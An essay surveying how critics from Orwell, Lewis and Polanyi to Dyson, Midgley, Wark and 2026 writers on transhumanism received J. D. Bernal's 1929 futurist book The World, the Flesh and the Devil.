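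The example of height shows that people can compare things without a perfect model. It is weaker evidence that they can do so without a shared standard, since everyone who compares heights already agrees on what height is. Haldane also denied that societies agree about morals as much as Lewis supposed, and noted that some had approved of killing babies and old people. If he was right, Lewis would find it hard to say what the Tao contains, but planners who rejected it would still have to decide what to want.

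### Planned science

George Orwell reviewed *That Hideous Strength* the day it was published and thought it would have been better without the supernatural parts. Other secular critics attacked what Bernal had written since becoming a Marxist.

In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued for planned science, in which society directs research towards ends it has chosen. The chemist Michael Polanyi and the Oxford zoologist John R. Baker led the opposition and helped to found the Society for Freedom in Science. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate their own work by choosing problems in light of what others have found, and that a central authority could not know enough to do this for them. He also linked Bernal's program to Stalin's central planning.

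Times Higher Education considers that last charge partly unfair. On the first page of his book, Bernal had warned that organization could destroy the originality science depends on, and he insisted that no civil service could run science. But he also cited the Soviet Union as a sign that freedom and efficiency could go together, while Trofim Lysenko was gaining power there. Lysenko's rise strongly supported Polanyi's argument. Lysenko's theories of heredity were false, and Tribune recounts that scientists and teachers who objected to them were persecuted while he had Stalin's patronage.

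The Second World War helped Bernal's case in Britain, because the government needed many of his proposals for planning and funding research and adopted them. In the 1960s a new government council on science policy denied that anyone could direct the advance of knowledge from the center. Bernal replied that a government could still give special support to growing fields, such as computers and biochemistry, which is roughly what governments have done since. On this point he and Polanyi disagreed more in principle than in practice. *Scientists in Society* (1949), the Spectator's review of Bernal's essay collection *The Freedom of Necessity*, took a similar view. The reviewer respected what Bernal had learned in the war, but thought that the right balance between planning and "obstinate originality" depended on the subject and the scientist, and that Bernal's generalities could not settle it.

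Very little of this dispute concerns Bernal's 1929 book, in which scientists direct society without being directed by anyone else. Lysenko's career is evidence against one of the book's predictions, that scientific institutions in a Soviet state would gradually become the government. In the 1940s the Soviet government was instead deciding what biologists could say. Bernal could have replied that he meant a state safe from attack, and that Stalin's was not safe.

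### Is goodness purely social?

The quarrel over ethics began with an essay in which Waddington argued that the course of evolution supplies a standard of good. Nature (1941) printed it with comments by churchmen, philosophers and scientists, and the same issue carried an article by Bernal on Marxist philosophy. In *What is Good?* (The Spectator, 1942), W. J. Turner objected that anyone could announce that the trend had changed and that lying now helped society to survive. Waddington, he argued, could deny this but not disprove it, and would not live long enough to see the outcome. Turner dismissed Bernal's contribution to the book under review in one sentence, as an old-fashioned attack on describing the world in human terms.

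Orwell made a related charge against Bernal himself in a 1946 editorial for the magazine Polemic. Bernal had argued in The Modern Quarterly that a planned society would need a different morality, with less concern for individual rectitude and more for social responsibility. Orwell took this to mean that people could drop almost any moral rule when politics required it. Bernal had exempted truthfulness and good fellowship, which he said were as old as humanity and needed no changing. But he offered no test for which other virtues were out of date, and Orwell had reason to worry about who would decide.

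Desmarais (2006), in *George Orwell and the Radial Scientific Left in Britain, 1945–1950*, argues that Orwell thought scientists especially prone to totalitarian habits of mind and saw Bernal and Haldane as examples. Desmarais holds that Orwell rejected communism because of the way the Soviet Union used science, whereas other historians have explained his hostility to such scientists by his anti-communism. If Desmarais is right, Orwell's suspicion would extend to the scientific rulers Bernal imagined in 1929, whose schools were to put scientific values above moral ones. But Orwell's editorial was about a 1940s essay, and neither he nor Lewis directly criticized the 1929 book, though the philosopher Mary Midgley later did.

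The Spectator's reviewer of *The Freedom of Necessity* in 1949 was less alarmed than Orwell and more bored. The essays dated from 1928 onwards, and the reviewer found the same political convictions in every one. Bernal wrote that "goodness is purely social" and that it must change when society changes. He also called beauty a social attitude and said that research never happens in a social vacuum. The reviewer answered that nothing else does either, and that the word "social" conveys very little if it covers everything.

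The objection is fair and can be taken further. If Bernal meant that people learn their morals from their society, hardly anyone would disagree. If he meant that whatever a society approves of is good, he had no moral ground for condemning the capitalist Britain he lived in, as he constantly did. He needed a standard for judging one society better than another, and calling morality "social" does not provide one.

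The 1929 book does not depend on this doctrine. In it, Bernal said that people's purposes change, with the educated Athenian as his example, but he did not say that the change makes the new purpose good. He told his readers to follow their own desires and to accept that an opponent might be equally right. This leaves him without an argument for mechanizing anyone who does not want it, but the position is more modest than the one he defended twenty years later.

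## Later readers from the 1968 foreword to 2026

Near the end of his life, Bernal wrote a foreword, dated November 1968, for a second edition. He said he had "a great attachment" to the book and that it still seemed to him "to have validity in its own right". He noted that since 1929 energy supplies had grown far beyond his predictions, rockets had reached space, and engineers had built lasers and electronic computers. He ranked the double helix, the structure of DNA, above all of these as "the greatest and most comprehensive idea in all science".

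In the 1968 foreword, Bernal still thought the chapter on the devil the most important, but said he had written it too much in Freudian terms, which he expected psychologists to abandon. The closing chapters, where he combined his separate forecasts, needed "most alteration and real predictive power". The last of these contains the rule of scientists and the human zoo, but he mentioned neither. He was admitting that the chapter was weak as forecasting, but he did not say whether he had also come to dislike what it forecast. He hoped that the study of animal behavior would help to deduce mankind's future from its origins, which is odd because he had expected people to leave those origins behind.

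### Dyson's sympathetic reading

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972, the year after Bernal died, and borrowed the book's title for it. In the text, which Michael McNeil later posted online, Dyson says that "astonishingly little" of the book had proved wrong or irrelevant. Dyson thought that people had disliked technology in 1929 because of gas warfare, much as they did in 1972 because of Hiroshima and Vietnam, and that the harm it had done affected only the details of Bernal's argument.

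Even the Moon landings made little difference to him. He compared the Apollo spacecraft to the airship R101, which was huge, beautiful, expensive and fragile. He expected space travel at a reasonable price within about fifty years, but admitted that his grounds were not essentially firmer than Bernal's. The fifty years ended in 2022, and nobody has yet emigrated from Earth.

Dyson made the split in humanity sound gentle. One species would follow technology and the other would keep to "the ancient folkways of natural living", and space was big enough for them to part without "intolerable strife". He left out the docile masses, the reduction of their numbers and the zoo, which were the parts of the book that most needed defending. He did warn that his summary was a crude oversimplification.

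According to *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists* (McCray, 2015), Dyson used Bernal's book as a starting point for his own predictions. Bernal wanted to replace flesh with machinery, whereas Dyson mostly wanted to redesign other living things. He saw strong arguments for a hundred-year moratorium on altering human genes, but he was willing to alter trees. He reasoned that comets have water, carbon and nitrogen, and lack only warmth and air. A tree whose leaves let in sunlight and trapped heat could grow on a comet and send oxygen down to people living among its roots. Gravity on a comet ten miles across is so weak that the trunk could grow hundreds of miles long. Nearer the sun, self-replicating machines would build the floating cities Bernal had imagined.

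Dyson expected giant bureaucracies to run the sunlit region, while small groups on the comets lived as they pleased. He disliked the idea of such bureaucracies, and in a letter that McCray quotes, he told Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who promoted space colonies, that O'Neill's standardized communities had "a bureaucratic quality which repels me". Scattering people across the comets partly answers Bernal's last chapter, since no ruling class could easily manage settlements billions of miles apart, but it does nothing for the people who stay on Earth.

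Dyson openly disagreed only at the end. He said Bernal had hoped to defeat the devil by "socialist organization and applied psychology". Dyson preferred to rely on the qualities that had carried the Pilgrims to Massachusetts, such as courage, common sense and good humor, and to keep them intact for centuries. His account fits the Marxist Bernal of the 1930s better than it fits the book, in which rationalized capitalism might also produce the necessary abundance. The disagreement is still serious, because keeping courage and good humor unaltered would rule out some of the control over feelings that Bernal expected mechanized men to have.

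Dyson made his own position harder to defend in 1979 by predicting "a million species" descended from humanity. In the passage, which McNeil quotes, he trusted natural selection to favor the sane ones. But selection favors whatever survives, whether or not it is good-humored.

### Midgley on salvation through science

The philosopher Mary Midgley thought visions like these did harm. In *Science As Salvation* (1992), she recalled that scientists in the seventeenth century studied nature to celebrate its creator. She argued that God has since moved into the background, but people still use ideas that once depended on him, including the idea that science can save them. She had explained in 1987 that a myth has "great symbolic power, which is independent of its truth", so she did not use the word to mean a false story. She regarded myth-making as a vital human function, but objected when scientists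 presented their myths as science.

Midgley's article *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, published the same year as the book, explains why readers fall for this. Midgley argues that science owes its authority largely to a moral reputation. People think scientists are honest, modest and unwilling to daydream, so they do not expect superstitions from them. She names two superstitions that people were hearing from scientists anyway: that progress is inevitable, and that people are really the same as computer programs.

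Midgley's main examples came long after Bernal. The biologist Edward O. Wilson recommended a mythology of science kept strong by "blind hopes" of a better future, and Midgley replied that nothing in any physical science justified such hopes. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler predicted an "Omega Point" at which life would control all matter and hold an infinite store of information. Midgley asked what the information was for. Following Aristotle, she argued that people store things to use them, so storage cannot be the aim of anything, let alone of everything. She suspected that the real aim was to escape death. Dyson had proposed that our descendants might survive as programs running on cosmic dust, saving energy by living slowly and hibernating. She wondered what they would do besides mathematics and quiet conversation when they woke up.

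Her point about storage is sound but limited. Aristotle himself thought contemplation worth pursuing for its own sake, and Midgley valued science because "we are beings that need in general to understand the world" (quoted in Gustafson, 1993, *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*). So the argument works against an infinite archive but not against a mind that enjoys what it knows. Bernal's compound minds are closer to the second, since they experience things no human can and put much of their energy into art.

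Midgley mentions Bernal only once in the article, and fairly kindly. She lists him with Haldane and Joseph Needham among the "Marxist polymaths" who were willing to tackle large questions as scientists, and regrets that later scientists, encouraged by the philosopher Karl Popper, ruled such questions out. In the book she quotes Bernal's prediction that man will "invade" the stars and "organize them for his own purposes". *Pork Pie in the Sky*, a 1992 editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, treats these lines as a concentrated example of the faults she found in such writers, including self-delusion and a "reckless appetite for power".

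Bernal writes like a conqueror here, but a star has no interests to injure, and the extract in the editorial omits a condition. Bernal allowed that people might one day have no use for the energy and would then want the stars only to look at. The human zoo is much better evidence of an appetite for power, because its subjects are people, and Lewis had worried about power over people. Bernal also promises less than Barrow and Tipler. He speaks of prolonging the life of the universe, not making it endless, and he could contemplate the end of consciousness without concluding that life before then was meaningless.

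Bernal also did not think progress was inevitable. He gave his scheme an even chance and called continued progress in each field an "arbitrary assumption". He wrote that people could leave the world and subdue the flesh "only if we first expel the devil", whom he considered as powerful as ever. Midgley's word "groundless" is harder to rebut, because even a probability needs grounds and Bernal never showed how he arrived at his.

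On his first page Bernal had anticipated part of Midgley's thesis. As religion gives way to science, he wrote, "the paradisical future of the soul fades before the Utopian future of the species". He thought modern reformers were as unrealistic as Buddhists and Christians, and less imaginative. He proposed to put desire aside and predict. Midgley said of Bertrand Russell's austere philosophy that the asceticism was bogus "because the indulgence is hidden under the counter". The remark suits Bernal too, since he went on to praise daring and call parts of the body useless.

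Midgley's criticism damages Bernal most where it concerns the body. In a passage that Gustafson quotes, she attacks the suggestion that the body is "a rather unsatisfactory ship in which the intellect has to sail", and the contempt for natural feeling that accompanies it. Bernal's case for surgery starts from nearly the same view. Midgley thought the idea was already distorting people's picture of what a human being is, so in her view it would do harm even if the brain-case was never built.

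She also expected anyone planning to redesign a creature to deal with the biology first. The editorial quotes her example of a biologist who wants to engineer winged pigs and must first explain how to get round the mammalian skeleton. She aimed this at Dyson's proposal to adapt people for outdoor life on Mars. Bernal could at least cite the experiment with a dog's brain, but he had no comparable evidence of what the operation would do to a human mind.

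Gustafson, a theologian who admired the book, thought Midgley had been unfair to Dyson, who openly gave up "any pretext of being scientifically respectable" before he began to speculate. Bernal could make the same defense, since he offered the brain-case "rather as a fable". Midgley's article answers this defense by arguing that readers take in the picture of the world whether or not they literally believe the details. The earliest known readers of Bernal's book don't support her argument, since one suspected a joke and another was appalled, but Dyson does. He was among Bernal's most attentive readers, and he adopted the colonies and the divided species without the menace. According to the editorial, Dyson, Barrow and Tipler all acknowledged Bernal's influence.

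### The Roses on the missing body

Midgley was defending the human body in general, while Rose and Rose, writing in 1999, were also interested in Bernal's own. He had once planned a biography in three colors, with red for his politics, blue for his science and purple for his sexual life. Nobody wrote it, and he and his executors arranged for the archives to hold back much of the private material for fifty years. The Roses found it ironic that this removed his body from the public record, just as human beings in his book, on their reading, evolve into "nothing other than disembodied intelligences".

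That description of the book is too strong. Mechanized man has more limbs and senses than he started with, and bodies disappear altogether only in a last stage that Bernal qualifies with "perhaps". The Roses also find an unshakeable optimism in everything he wrote from 1929 onwards, which is hard to reconcile with even odds and a possible revolt against machinery.

Their accounts of his private life are more useful. Bernal believed in sexual freedom for men and women equally, without possessiveness. Some of the women thought the affairs had often been harder on them than on him. One lover in the United States was supposed not to mind the long separations, but she did. These accounts draw attention to a gap in his forecast, though they can't refute it. Bernal replaces pregnancy with one of Haldane's artificial wombs but does not say who would bring up the child. He divides humanity by its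 willingness to change but never considers whether men and women would have the same reasons to want change, or the same chance of joining the scientists.

### Method, art and the 2017 reissue

Some later readers have valued the book mainly as an early attempt at forecasting. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of the idea that machines might evolve, calls it perhaps Bernal's most futuristic work and presents it as an inquiry into how to study the future "in a scientifically defensible way". *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a reading list on the far future of the universe, includes it alongside Haldane's *Daedalus* and Russell's *Icarus*. Bernal himself said in 1968 that his method had worked least well when he combined the separate fields.

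The left-wing publisher Verso reissued the book in 2017 with an introduction by the theorist McKenzie Wark. According to Pistelli's *J. D. Bernal, The World, the Flesh, and the Devil* (2018), Wark defended the book's relevance by arguing that the left has to deal with science, not just philosophy and art, in an age when human activity is changing the whole planet. Wark also argued that the left needs some mood other than the misery Wark associates with the philosopher Theodor Adorno. Wark saw in the early Bernal "the aesthetics of Oscar Wilde", enlarged until the cosmos became a work of art.

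The comparison with Wilde is a good one. Pistelli quotes Bernal's claim that progress replaces "an indifferent chance environment" with a deliberate one, and that deciding what form such a universe should take is "nothing more nor less than art". Treating that decision as art gives Bernal's future a purpose that the Omega Point lacks. It also raises the question of who the artist is, since in the last chapter scientists make the choices for everyone. Wark's two grounds give the left reasons to read Bernal, but not reasons to think he was right.

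Pistelli gave the book three stars out of five. The link with Wilde charmed him, and he shared Wark's wonder that the left could once write with such confidence, but he also thought there were good reasons to mistrust utopias of every political kind. Like Midgley, he saw religion in the book, and he thought Bernal acknowledged this in the title but often forgot it as he wrote. He blamed the decline of Bernal's reputation on Bernal's Marxism and defense of Stalinism, which count against Bernal's political judgment but not directly against a book he wrote in his twenties.

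Pistelli himself objects to the last chapter, which he pictures as the scientists leaving for the stars while a "psychoanalyzed bovine mankind" grazes on the Earth. He concluded that "no one party or guild—not even my own—should have total control". Including his own guild, writers and artists, improves the argument. Haldane had answered Lewis by saying that scientists behave rather better than other people, but even if that is true, it doesn't answer an objection to anybody having total control.

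### Arguments about the same future in 2026

The Gifford Lectures website's summary of Midgley's series, written soon after her death, suggests that people have moved their hope of salvation from science to technology, and gives the veneration of Elon Musk as an example. People still argue over that hope, often discussing Bernal's themes without focusing on him.

In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism against recent books by Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker. Transhumanism is the view that people can use knowledge and technology to improve the human condition. Kirsch fears a world without human beings. Ćirković replies that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Simple cells survived the arrival of complex ones, and birds and lizards still live alongside mammals. Bernal had made the same point about the fish that stayed in the sea. But the danger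 in Bernal's last chapter comes from planning rather than natural selection, so the survival of bacteria is not evidence of what the planners would choose.

Becker doubts that people could live away from the Earth. In a passage Ćirković quotes, he argues that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were coming, people would have a better chance here than on a Mars base, because without supplies the colonists "would definitely die". Ćirković answers that every settlement depends on supplies at first and that a Martian one would almost certainly outgrow the need. Becker is right about the early years, and Ćirković doesn't say how long they would last. Bernal avoided the problem by having his colonists build with asteroids and live on sunlight.

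Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by saying both that people will not leave the Earth and that the attempt will drain money from worthier causes. The two claims are compatible, because a failed project can still be ruinously expensive. Likewise, a reader can think both that Bernal's brain-case would never work and that hoping for it does harm.

In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, published in *The Nation*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) attacks the idea, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has promoted, that people should merge with intelligent machines. Torres expects that minds copied into computers could share memories and personality traits until they lost their boundaries and became one hive mind. Torres does not mention Bernal, but this hive mind resembles Bernal's compound mind, with software in place of brains. Bernal thought the joined brains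 would keep some individuality, but software that people can copy and edit freely might not keep even that.

Torres accepts technologies that improve people's lives as human beings, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, and rejects those that would turn people into something else. Bernal's account of how desires change makes this distinction hard to maintain, because someone used to one device may want the next. Torres warns against becoming used to small steps and recommends boycotts, protests and regulation while there is still time, whereas Bernal thought the majority would notice too late.

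Torres and Bernal also disagree about who would make the transition. Torres expects billionaires to shut everyone else out, while Bernal expected most people not to want to follow. Torres predicts that those left behind will be enslaved and then eliminated. People would fight that fate if they saw it coming, but Bernal's contented majority would be much harder to persuade that anything was wrong.
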